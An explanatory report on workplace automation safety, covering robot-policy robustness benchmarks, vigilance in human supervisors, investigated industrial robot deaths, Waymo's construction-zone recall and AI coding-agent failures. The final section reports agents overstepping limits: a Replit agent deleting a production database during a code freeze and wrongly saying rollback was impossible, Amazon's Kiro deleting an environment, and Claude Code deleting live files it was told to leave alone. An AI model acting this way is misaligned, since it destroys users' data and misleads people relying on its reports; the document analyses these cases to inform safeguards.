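*ICME 2026 Grand Challenge on Cross-Scenario Defect Detection and Fine-Grained Severity Grading* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that tested models on images of semiconductor wafers from production lines that the training data did not cover. Two of the 14 ranked teams got a perfect score for telling defect-free wafers from defective ones. The top five all scored above 0.82 on this task, but eight of the other nine scored below 0.56, which the organisers attribute to false alarms. One of the two perfect teams trained its screening model on 720 defect-free images, more than twice the 319 in the contest's training set, so extra data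 may explain part of its lead. Both teams were much weaker at naming the type of defect. The contest gave no matching scores for familiar production lines, so it does not show how much worse the models did on new ones.

Most research on automated inspection has focused on manufacturing, where positions are tightly controlled and the number of product types is limited. *Kaputt* (Hofer, 2025) introduced more than 230,000 images from retail logistics warehouses, where goods vary widely in appearance and position. Methods that score up to 99.9% on factory benchmarks performed worse on these images.

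### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Some newer robot arms run on vision-language-action models, which learn from recorded demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these models in simulation, on tasks such as picking up a can of soup. The researchers changed one condition at a time, such as the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the lighting or the layout of the objects.

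*DIVA* (2026) counts 10,030 altered tasks in the benchmark, 1,599 of them with a changed camera view. Under the official rules, a model trains only on the standard demonstrations and attempts each altered task once. A camera score near 60% therefore has a margin of error of a little over 2 points either way, so the large drops are not due to chance.

OpenVLA-OFT, one of the stronger models, completed 97% of the unaltered tasks. Its success rate fell to 60% when the camera moved and to 37% when the arm started from a different pose, but only to 86% under changed lighting and 77% with a changed layout. Another model, π0, fell from 94% to 16% with a moved camera and to 7% with a new starting pose. A buyer could not have predicted from the scores on the unaltered tasks that π0 was much more fragile.

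When the main camera moved, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with a second camera on the robot's wrist completed 60% of tasks, compared with 17% for a version without one. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main view entirely, three models with wrist cameras still completed between 43% and 67% of tasks. Success fell to almost zero when the researchers blacked out both views.

Several models ignored extra objects on the table but failed when the target object was somewhere new, which suggests that they had learned where to reach more than which object to reach for. Some also hardly used the instruction. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without the instruction as with it. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success dropped nearly to zero, and the arm often carried on with the original task. In a factory, this would matter to anyone who expected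 a new instruction to redirect the machine.

Models from 2026 do better, though unevenly. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes actions relative to the camera's view instead of in fixed room coordinates, so that a changed viewpoint disrupts the link between image and movement less. *ΔWAM* (2026) uses a model that also predicts how the scene will change. The table compares their success rates with the best result from the original ten models on each kind of change.

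| What changed | Best of ten models, 2025 | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, May 2026 | *ΔWAM*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera view | 66% | 70% | 61% |
| Arm's starting pose | 50% | 66% | 96% |
| Lighting | 92% | 98% | 87% |
| Object layout | 77% | 82% | 58% |

ΔWAM scores 98% on unaltered tasks and almost as well from a new starting pose, but it handles a changed layout worse than the best of the original ten models. Its strongest competitor scored about 76% on camera changes, which is better than any of those ten but still far below normal performance. A model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost less than 2 points under changed lighting but fell from 89% to 10% when the camera moved. A buyer who read only the lighting result could easily think the robot was robust in general.

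All these figures come from simulation, and they don't show how a task failed. An arm that stops short of a bowl counts the same as one that sweeps it onto the floor. Factories can prevent some of the changes. Bolting a camera down and checking its position every morning is simpler than training a model to tolerate every viewpoint, but factories have less control over where each object lies.

### Detecting people on work sites

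Building sites and yards use software to detect people, vehicles and protective equipment such as helmets. *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which detectors of protective gear reached a mean average precision above 0.85 on construction images. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed objects and false detections. Later detectors, trained on larger datasets, still lost accuracy when the light varied or when workers were partly hidden or stood close together. The review does not quantify this loss, so it cannot show how much later detectors have improved in these conditions.

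Each pixel of an event camera records changes in brightness, whereas an ordinary camera takes full pictures at regular intervals. In *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026), event cameras helped in dim light and with fast-moving objects, while a good ordinary camera did as well or better in bright scenes. Using both together worked better than using either alone in every lighting condition, and adding an event camera doesn't require retraining an existing camera system.

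Flickering lamps can flood an event camera's sensor with irrelevant signals, and so can dense patterns common on building sites, such as scaffolding or the steel mesh in reinforced concrete. Tests in the dark also don't establish how well a system works in dust or fog. The railway field tests by Yan and Bengtsson, where radar outperformed cameras, are more relevant to fog.

Accuracy per image is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a person usually appears in many images. Suppose a detector misses a worker in 20% of images and the camera takes ten images a second. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the worker in all ten would be about 1 in 10 million (0.2 to the power of ten). But a dust cloud can cause misses in many successive images, just as it can make redundant sensors fail together. Test results for moving machines should therefore include how long a person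 goes undetected, and at what distance, as well as the share of correct images.

### People who watch machines

Companies often rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a simulated radar display for infrequent signals. Their accuracy declined markedly within the first 30 minutes, according to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*. Many later experiments have reproduced this decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

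People can miss more signals because they become worse at telling signals from harmless events or because they become more reluctant to report them. Researchers separate the two with a measure of sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of real signals a person reports, F is the share of harmless events the person reports by mistake, and z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

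In an invented example, an inspector starts a shift catching 90% of defects and wrongly flagging 5% of sound items, which gives a d′ of about 2.9. Two hours later, the inspector catches only 75% of defects. If wrong flags have also fallen, to 1.2%, d′ is still about 2.9 and the inspector has only become more cautious about flagging items. If wrong flags have stayed at 5%, d′ has dropped to 2.3 and the inspector has become worse at telling defective items from sound ones.

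The pace of work seems to affect which of these happens. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, describes a pattern in which sensitivity declines when events arrive quickly, while at a slow pace people mainly become more reluctant to respond, but it notes that the evidence for this is loose. If the pattern holds, a slower conveyor or shorter shifts might help on a fast line, while occasional practice alarms might do more for a guard watching a quiet screen.

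Suppose a camera system checks 1,000 bottles an hour using the inspection model described earlier, whose alarms are correct only about 16% of the time when one item in a hundred is defective. It would pass about 59 bottles an hour to an inspector. If it started rejecting everything, as Muhamath's model did under noise, the inspector would have to check all 1,000, of which only one in a hundred is defective. The work would be faster and more monotonous, and the pattern in the human experiments suggests that the inspector might miss more defects. This is a prediction, because none of the benchmarks included a human inspector.

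People can become careless about checking after false alarms, and they can trust reliable equipment too much when it raises no alarm. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how automation turns people from active controllers into passive supervisors of systems that very rarely fail. Operators can become complacent and, when something goes wrong, struggle to find the cause or choose the right action. Similar over-trust occurs at mines with driverless trucks.

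Over-trust is hard to recognise before a robot's performance drops. An operator who accepts every decision usually does well when the robot is right 97% of the time, but does much worse after a change cuts its success rate to 60%.

People can be slower or less accurate when they take control after an automated system fails than when they work without automation all along, according to *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. The paper ranks automation by how much of a task it handles, from gathering information through analysing it and recommending a decision to carrying out the action. It cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that more automation lowered workload and improved routine performance but worsened people's awareness of the situation and their performance after a failure.

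More automation therefore reduces total errors only if it fails rarely enough. In a hypothetical case, operators make 20 errors per 1,000 hours with light automation and 5 with heavy automation, but they mishandle 10% of takeovers with light automation and 40% with heavy. If the automation fails f times in 1,000 hours, the totals are 20 + 0.1f and 5 + 0.4f, so heavy automation produces fewer errors as long as f is below 50. A change in conditions that raises the failure rate above that threshold can make heavy automation the worse choice. The threshold would be lower if mishandled takeovers were more dangerous than routine errors, as they may be.

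Researchers disagree about how well laboratory results transfer to ordinary jobs. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decline in vigilance over time largely results from the artificial tasks that experimenters impose. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* counters that people also get worse at detecting critical events in realistic studies of automated driving, and that researchers have seen similar declines in surveillance and military monitoring.

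Laboratory tests could also make supervisors look better than they are. Experimenters need several failures per session to measure anything, so participants may learn to expect them, while a worker might go a year without seeing one. Workers may also be more tired than volunteers. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes crews who have to deploy and monitor autonomous vehicles before they search the vehicles' sea-floor data for underwater threats with the help of automatic cues.

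### What a drop in accuracy means for accidents

These tests measure error rates under conditions that the researchers chose, often because they expected them to be difficult. They don't measure accident rates, which also depend on how often those conditions occur, how often an error leads to a dangerous movement or omission, how often someone is exposed to it, and how often the safeguards fail. For example, if a robot's success rate drops 37 points when its camera is out of position, but that happens only 1% of the time, its average success rate falls by less than 0.4 points.

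Suppose a robot in a fenced cell attempts 1,000 picks a day and a knocked camera cuts its success rate from 97.1% to 59.7%, as happened to OpenVLA-OFT in simulation. Failed picks rise from 29 to 403 a day. If one in 50 causes a jam that somebody has to clear by hand, people enter the cell about eight times a day instead of roughly once every two days. If the safety interlock has been taped down, each entry risks an injury. The case is still fairly reassuring, because a manager would probably stop a line that performed this badly before the end of the week.

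A smaller drop may be more dangerous because nobody acts on it. If success slips from 97.1% to 95.1%, jams become about 70% more frequent, and the line could run like that for months. Benchmarks tend to emphasise large drops, which a factory is most likely to notice.

The danger from inspection errors is usually to people outside the factory. A missed crack in an aero-engine blade endangers people on the aircraft, although later inspections and tests may still catch it. A surge of false rejects mostly wastes money and the inspectors' attention.

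Test scores are most informative about accidents when the learned component is the main protection, as on a vehicle that shares its route with pedestrians. If dust raises the share of people the detector misses from 1% to 5%, and everything else works as well as in clear air, the risk of a collision at each encounter also rises fivefold. The actual increase would probably be larger, because dust also makes it harder for pedestrians to see the vehicle and for anyone supervising by video to see the pedestrians.

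## Physical accidents that were investigated case by case

Accident investigators start with an injury or a loss and work backwards through the machine, its safeguards and the people around it. They can establish details that benchmarks don't include, such as who pressed a button and where a colleague was standing. Six events or series of events between 2015 and 2026 have enough public information to compare, although several inquiries are unfinished. In four of them, a machine killed a worker who was within reach because the machine needed clearing, testing or repair.

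### Machines that restarted with someone inside

In December 2015 a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water-bottling plant in Washington State. *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (Washington State FACE Program, 2018), from a state programme that investigates deaths at work, reconstructs the accident. The plant used these forklifts to move pallets, and they navigated by lasers and reflectors. When safety sensors detected an obstacle in the path ahead, the vehicle stopped and sounded an alarm until somebody removed the obstacle.

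Long strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks. Employees said the strips frequently hung into the sensors' field, where the vehicle treated them as obstacles. Investigators believe the man bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the sensors' field, to pull a strip away. Once the plastic was gone, the vehicle resumed its task and lowered the forks, crushing him against its wheel cover. The programme labels this account preliminary, and part of it is inferred, because the first colleague to look saw the man already slumped over the vehicle.

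The sensors apparently worked as intended. The weakness was the restart rule, which let the vehicle move when the sensor field was empty, even though that field did not include the space under the forks. A much better obstacle detector pointing the same way would have made no difference. Nothing in the account suggests that the vehicle had a learned component.

The manufacturer's manual required workers to trigger an emergency stop before removing an obstacle. The vehicle then could not move until someone reset it by hand. The slideshow version of *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* shows a stop button and a pull rope on each side of the vehicle, and a sticker forbidding work under the forks. These protections relied on workers taking an extra step when the vehicle had already stopped and looked safe. Because false alarms were frequent, workers probably had many chances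 to learn that skipping the step usually did no harm.

After the death, the company trained employees to use the emergency stop and to cut plastic away with a long-handled tool. The investigators advised employers to use better written procedures, training and spot checks. They did not recommend redesigning the vehicle to require a manual restart every time, which would also have protected someone who forgot the procedure.

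The same programme documented a related accident with a demolition robot that has no autonomy. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe it in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*. The operator wore the machine's remote control at his waist. While moving a power cable, he bumped the control against the machine, which moved and pinned him against a wall. He had not put the machine in emergency stop mode either.

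In September 2026, two workers at a food factory in Goseong, a county in the south of South Korea, entered the area around a palletiser, a robot arm that stacks goods on pallets, to check a fault. One came out, assumed the other had too, and pressed the reset button, restarting the robot. The arm crushed the second man, a contractor's employee in his forties, against a pallet, and he died four days later. NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026) relays this account from a disclosure by Ottogi, the food company with which the factory is affiliated.

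Seoul Shinmun attributes much the same version to the police. *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the fault arose during a test of stacking goods for export. Staff fixed it and sent the workers out, but the man stayed behind to tidy the products on the pallet. The difference matters for prevention because in Ottogi's version a colleague made a wrong assumption about one person, while in the other a group restarted the line without checking that the area was empty.

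Lockout and tagout would have helped in both versions. Lockout means cutting a machine's power and padlocking the switch, and tagout means hanging a tag there to show who is at work. If each worker has a separate lock and keeps the key, nobody can restart the machine while a colleague is still inside. The labour ministry found that nobody had applied lockout or tagout, according to 최 (2026), in *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황*. It also found that the man's normal job was driving a forklift, not maintaining robots. At the end of September, police and the ministry were still investigating why he was there and whether anyone was supervising.

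Seoul Shinmun describes the robot as one that recognises products before pressing and packing them, so it may have had a camera and a learned model. But no published account suggests that recognition failed. The arm moved because somebody pressed a button, so even if the robot used AI, the AI did not cause the accident.

An ice factory near Osaka had a very similar accident without a robot. In September 2025, a mechanical rake that levels and moves stored ice started while workers were cleaning it and replacing parts, and it struck three of them. In February 2026, the local labour inspectorate referred the company and its president to prosecutors on suspicion of failing to set a starting signal and to appoint someone to give it (羽曳野労働基準監督署, *労働安全衛生法違反の疑いで書類送検*, 2026). These precautions cost almost nothing and are just as useful around a robot.

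### Machines that stayed live during testing and repair

Lockout helps less when the job requires the machine to have power. In November 2023, also in Goseong, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant killed a man in his forties who worked for a company that installs industrial robots. He was there to check whether the robot, which lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets, was working properly. It pressed him against the conveyor and crushed his head and chest.

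The first reports described a failure of machine perception. The Korea Times (2023), citing a news agency report attributed to police, said the robot had apparently identified the man as a box. The headline of The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* added "after confusing him with box of vegetables", and Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* made the same claim.

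Two days after the death, police rejected this explanation. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of investigations at the local police station describes the robot as a simple machine for moving boxes, without advanced AI. Another officer, who spoke anonymously, said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". According to the officer, the robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes, and security video showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the arm.

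In both versions a sensor reading triggered the movement, but they imply different remedies. Better recognition might have saved the man if the robot mistook him for a box, but better recognition of boxes would not have helped if it correctly detected one he was holding. In the second case, the robot needed a way to detect people, or a mode that prevented full-speed movement with someone beside it. Industrial robots usually have a slow manual mode for such work, in which the arm moves only while a person holds down a switch. It is unclear from the police statements whether this robot had one and whether the man had selected it.

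Kim reports in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* that police thought human error was a more likely cause than a machine fault. That was an early judgement, and it doesn't settle whether the design was adequate. Someone checking a box sensor may well hold a box in front of it, so a designer could have foreseen the situation. Kim also mentions that a robot at a car-parts factory in Gunsan had seriously injured a worker that March, again while the worker was examining it.

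The death of Ronald Adams at Stellantis's engine plant in Dundee, Michigan, in April 2025 is harder to assess because most of the public information comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Adams, 63, was repairing a large industrial washer for engine parts. A gantry, a robotic arm that travels on an overhead frame, carried parts between the washer and a conveyor. A programmer from the supplier, Fives Cinetic, quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2025), said engineers program such gantries for "speed, accuracy, and repeatability". That describes a preprogrammed robot, and no account mentions machine learning.

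The allegations come from a lawsuit by Adams's widow. Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, a Serbian newspaper article, summarises court documents that the Detroit News had obtained. Two colleagues went on a break, and one returned a few minutes later to find Adams pinned between the arm and the conveyor. The lawsuit alleges that the plant lacked adequate guards and safe working procedures. It also alleges that someone had used a special key to bypass the washer's safety mechanism electronically, so that Adams could work on the washer while the arm next to it was not in a safe state.

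Fives Cinetic replied that the accident would not have happened if Stellantis had followed safe working procedures. ClubAlfa's *Corporate safety mantras fail* reports that lawyers for the plant similarly blamed the deliberate bypassing of safety protocols. Neither argument establishes who used the key, and the family's lawyer says there is no evidence that it was Adams. According to the court documents, a worker had reported two days before the death that the robotic system moved while in a test mode. If that problem contributed, the control system may have been at fault as well as the safeguard. The judge refused Stellantis's request to dismiss the case, but this does not establish that the allegations are true.

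Workers also told the World Socialist Web Site (2025) that lockout was virtually non-existent during the plant's refit, which was more than a year behind schedule, and that managers admitted distributing "cheater keys" widely. These statements are weaker evidence than a regulator's finding because the outlet ran its own inquiry and is openly hostile to both the company and the union. The state regulator had not published a finding by July 2026, according to the site's *1 year since the IWA-RFC hearing on the death of Ronald Adams* (2026), and Novosti described the official investigation as still open in August.

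A completed investigation can be much more definite. In March 2024 a packing machine crushed a worker at a paper mill in Camas, Washington. By August the state regulator had concluded that the machine had no guards to keep people out and that the company had not followed basic procedures to prevent accidental starts. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Camas paper mill fined nearly $650,000 following machine operator death* (2024) states that these violations contributed directly to the death. The description does not mention a robot or AI, but the failings closely resemble those the family alleges at Dundee.

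### Machines that steered into trouble

In July 2021, a collision between three robots started a fire at a warehouse of the online grocer Ocado in Erith, south-east London, as Bateman (2021) reported in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*. In such warehouses, wheeled robots run along a grid above stacks of crates and lift out the goods for each order. As far as the published accounts show, nobody was servicing anything at the time.

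Ocado said more tentatively that the fire "appears to have been caused by" the collision, according to Logistics Manager's *Three AMRs collide resulting in fire at Ocado Erith warehouse*. London Fire Brigade's *Fire at commercial property* (2021), written the day after the fire began, lists the cause as under investigation. About 100 firefighters took more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control.

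The safety measures outside the robots worked well. Around 800 staff left before the fire brigade arrived, and no injuries were reported. Retail Systems' *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision* includes Ocado's statement that the sprinklers had come on, and Retail Insight Network quotes the company's estimate that the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid. Ocado still had to cancel thousands of orders.

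None of this explains why the robots collided. Routing software might have sent two of them to the same square, or a robot might have failed to carry out a correct command because of a worn wheel, a weak brake or a lost signal. Only the first would be a software fault, and even that could lie in ordinary written rules rather than a learned component. AI Incident Database's *Incident 126* lists the fire as harm from an AI system that Ocado allegedly developed and deployed, but the public evidence establishes only that robots collided, not that a learned component made an error. An earlier fire, which destroyed Ocado's Andover warehouse in 2019, followed an electrical fault, according to CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service*.

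The evidence against the software is far stronger for Waymo's driverless taxis, which repeatedly entered freeway construction zones in 2026, because the company itself reported the defect to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars might "enter and drive at speed in freeway construction zones" because the software could fail to recognise the zone, give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

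In the first failure, the car does not detect that the road is closed. In the second, it might detect the closure but rate staying out of the closed area as more dangerous, perhaps because of fast traffic in the next lane. More training images of cones would help only with the first. Waymo's description does not identify which part of the software failed each time, or whether that part was learned. But Waymo's driving system relies heavily on learned models, so this is the clearest of the cases in which AI itself probably made the mistake.

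The Washington Times (2026) lists the incidents that led to the recall. In the Phoenix area, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones of a lane closure on May 18. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) lists the remedy as a software update to detect construction zones and avoid entering them.

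Waymo resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On November 5, three more cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. The department called the operation "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were present in the zones the cars kept entering (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the Route 101 encounters caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

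The 16 construction-zone entries with published dates happened on just four days. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so a layout that leads one car to drive in can lead several to do so within hours. Confusing signs can mislead many human drivers too, but those drivers don't all have the same habits. A road crew that sees one car enter may therefore see more soon after.

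The cones and signs were also a weak safeguard, because they protect workers only if a driver, human or not, recognises and obeys them. A heavy barrier or a parked truck can stop a car even if the driver does not. The car had no human driver to take over, and in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, said it sped up despite construction signs and lights.

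The November entries came after the recall update and, according to the department, despite an earlier restriction, so the repair had not solved the whole problem. It may still have helped, but judging that would require knowing how many closures Waymo's cars encountered before and after June, including those they handled correctly. That number may have changed when Waymo expanded its California service area in August.

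### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots appeared in several alarming videos in 2025 and 2026, but they have caused little that resembles an investigated accident. The clearest report of an injury at work is from December 2025, when a G1 robot made by the Chinese company Unitree kicked an engineer while copying human movements in a test. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) classes this as an AI incident because a malfunction caused the engineer pain.

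That classification is weak evidence of a malfunction, since software wrote the entry after the video had spread online. If the robot was copying a kick that a person had just made, it did what its designers intended but too close to someone, and the remedy would be more distance or a barrier rather than a better model.

The other reports do not describe a robot injuring a worker. An engineer testing a Unitree robot in China narrowly avoided a kick to the face, according to iefimerida.gr's *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία* (2026). In Macau, a woman needed hospital treatment in March 2026 after noticing a humanoid robot behind her, but police said it had not touched her. CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* reports that most impressive displays by such robots are preprogrammed or remotely operated, so an injury caused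 by one would not necessarily involve a decision by AI.

The most serious allegations come from a former safety engineer at the US company Figure AI, who says the company fired him for raising concerns. OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025) summarises his claim that the robots could fracture a human skull. According to Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the lawsuit also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep in the refrigerator. Near misses like the one alleged here rarely become public without a lawsuit.

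### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the machine sensed | What it did | Safeguard missing, bypassed or inadequate | Basis of the account | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless forklift, 2015 | Plastic, then a clear path | Lowered its forks onto a worker | Emergency stop not used, automatic restart | State investigation, preliminary | No learned component reported |
| Ocado fire, 2021 | Unknown | Three robots collided | None identified; sprinklers and evacuation worked | Company statements | Unknown |
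| Goseong packing robot, 2023 | Probably a box in a man's hands | Pressed him against a conveyor | No reported means of detecting people | Early police statements | No advanced AI, police said |
| Dundee gantry, 2025 | Unknown | Pinned a worker against a conveyor | Interlock allegedly bypassed, guards allegedly inadequate | Lawsuit; state inquiry open in August 2026 | No learned component reported |
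| Unitree G1 kick, 2025 | Human movements to copy | Kicked an engineer | Apparently no safe distance | Video and machine-written entry | Unclear |
| Goseong palletiser, 2026 | Products | Restarted after a reset | No lockout or tagout | Ministry's early findings; inquiry open in September 2026 | At most present |
| Waymo closures, 2026 | Missed the closure or gave it too little weight | Drove in at speed | Only cones and signs, no driver | Company's recall report, state ban | Driving software erred |

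All four people who died had been clearing an obstruction, testing, repairing or dealing with the aftermath of a fault. These cases were selected partly because they are well known or recent, so they are not a reliable measure of how common this pattern is. Layne's broader set of US deaths is a better guide. The individual cases illustrate how a fault brings people close to a machine when its state is least certain.

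In two of the four deaths, the immediate danger was a machine restarting, once automatically and once at a colleague's command. Only in the palletiser case has an official inquiry reported that the machine was not locked out. At Dundee, an interlock was allegedly bypassed, but this has not been confirmed.

Among the deaths, only the one in Goseong in 2023 had headlines that clearly blamed machine intelligence. Police contradicted reports that the robot had mistaken a man for a box. They blamed probable human error and did not report a missing lockout or gate. Coverage of the 2026 death in the same county mostly led with the restart or with a worker caught in machinery. Novosti's headline on Dundee translates as "Robot killed a worker" and does not mention AI. Headlines about Waymo's driverless cars in construction zones matched what the company told the regulator.

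A single well-documented case can disprove a general assurance. The forklift death showed that a vehicle is not necessarily safe to approach just because it stops for obstacles. Investigators can also identify a remedy from one case, such as requiring a manual restart, without knowing how often the accident happens.

Employees at the bottling plant said that plastic often set off alarms, but the published account gives no number. If workers cleared an obstruction ten times a day, they did so about 3,650 times a year. If they cleared one twice a week, the total was only about 100, and one death would imply a risk per clearance about 35 times higher.

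Investigations also cover few of the accidents. When Washington State published its forklift report, the national database of FACE investigations contained only two other robot deaths, from 1984 and 2001, according to Claims Journal. Including the Washington death, it held two from 1992 to 2017, a period for which Layne counted 41. Workers who reached under the forks and pulled the plastic away unharmed would normally not appear in that database or in ordinary injury records.

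## Failures of AI agents in software and office work

A software agent can delete a company's records, interrupt a service or submit a form that nobody meant to send. Workplace inspectors seldom investigate these failures, and most public accounts come from customers who lost data, the company behind the agent, or employees who speak anonymously.

### How an agent damages a live system

An agent works in a loop. A language model receives text containing its instructions and the results of earlier steps, then outputs a command. Ordinary software, called scaffolding, runs the command and adds the result to the text before the next step. The model receives information about the system it is changing only through this text.

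Suppose a firm keeps two databases with the same layout. The production database holds customers' live orders, and the test database holds copies. Someone asks an agent to empty the test database, but an earlier step left the connection pointing at production, so the agent is mistaken about which database it will empty. Its password allows it to delete live data, which the task never required. The delete command takes effect at once, with no recycle bin. The scaffolding runs the command without asking anyone or checking the target against a list of protected databases.

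Changing any one of these four conditions would have prevented the loss or made it temporary. For example, if the password had granted narrower access, the same mistake would have produced only an error message.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts such causes into three groups. System factors include training and scaffolding, contextual factors include the task and the tools, and cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. In the invented firm, the agent's confusion is a cognitive error, the broad password is a contextual factor, and the missing check is a system factor. The groups can overlap, but they help to identify who can fix each cause. For example, the firm can quickly limit what the password gives access to, but only the developer can retrain the model.

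Rare errors add up across many agents, as they do across a fleet of machines. Fifty agents that each run 200 commands a day run 10,000 in total, and asking a person to approve every one would require monotonous monitoring, which people do badly. It makes more sense to ask for approval only before deletions and other drastic steps, provided the scaffolding can recognise them.

### The Replit deletion

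In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin was building an application with the agent, which creates software from customers' descriptions of what they want. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change. He had also told the agent to show him proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025).

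The freeze was only an instruction and, like the sticker on the forklift in Washington State, it did not prevent harm. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, so the agent evidently had access to live data while doing development work.

Lemkin then asked about a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state. The agent replied that this was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. According to his posts, reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent either made up its answer or didn't know about the recovery options.

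That second error could have done more lasting damage than the first. A customer who believed the reply might have started rebuilding from scratch and let the usable backup expire. In an essay that discusses how to repair damage after AI errors, Vanlightly calls it lucky that Lemkin ignored the advice.

When Lemkin pressed the agent for reasons, one of its replies was that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model generates such an explanation afterwards, in response to a question. The wording may reflect how people usually explain mistakes more than what led to the command.

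Masad called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. It also improved its rollback system and developed a planning-only mode, in which customers can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. According to The Stack, Masad said Replit already had backups and a one-click restore.

The separation is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it works even if the agent misunderstands or ignores an instruction. It helps less when a customer wants an agent to repair something in production, since that agent needs access to live data. Those customers depend more on approval steps and backups.

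### Outages and lost files

In a disputed case, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon engineers had let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, change a system in December 2025, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's summary, this caused a 13-hour outage of a service that customers use to track their cloud costs. A senior employee told the newspaper that at least two outages had occurred in which engineers let an agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

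Amazon rejected this account. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the same problem could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said the interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. TechTarget notes that Amazon acknowledged only one such event.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A role with excessive permissions makes a deletion possible, but something still has to issue the command. If Kiro issued it, the permissions and the agent's decision both caused the outage, because either tighter permissions or a different decision would have prevented it. Amazon's argument strongly supports tighter access controls, which protect against careless engineers as well as agents. It is a weaker reason to exclude AI from the causes, because an engineer with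 the same permissions might not have deleted a working environment to fix a fault.

Amazon and the employees also both have reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's managers wanted 80% of developers to use it every week. The employees were anonymous, and outsiders cannot compare their version with Amazon's internal review. Engadget also mentions a far more disruptive 15-hour outage in October 2025, which Amazon attributed to a bug in automation software, so serious outages can also happen without an AI agent.

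In September 2026 a developer reported losing about 48,000 files to Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked for 11 repairs to software for analysing stock options and told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the repairs went well. The last involved clearing out an old test environment that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location. These junctions pointed to the live files, so the clean-up followed them and deleted those files.

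The clean-up removed about 55,550 files in under two minutes, though only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. It also destroyed the files' backup, the stored contents of the project's version history, because the clean-up could reach that too. Commenters blamed the developer for keeping no remote copy. A remote copy would have limited the loss but would not have prevented the deletion.

This account is detailed and technically plausible, but it rests on one Reddit post that has since disappeared. A script written by a programmer could make the same mistake with junctions. The difference here is that the developer had apparently let the agent both write and run the script, which left the agent to check it too.

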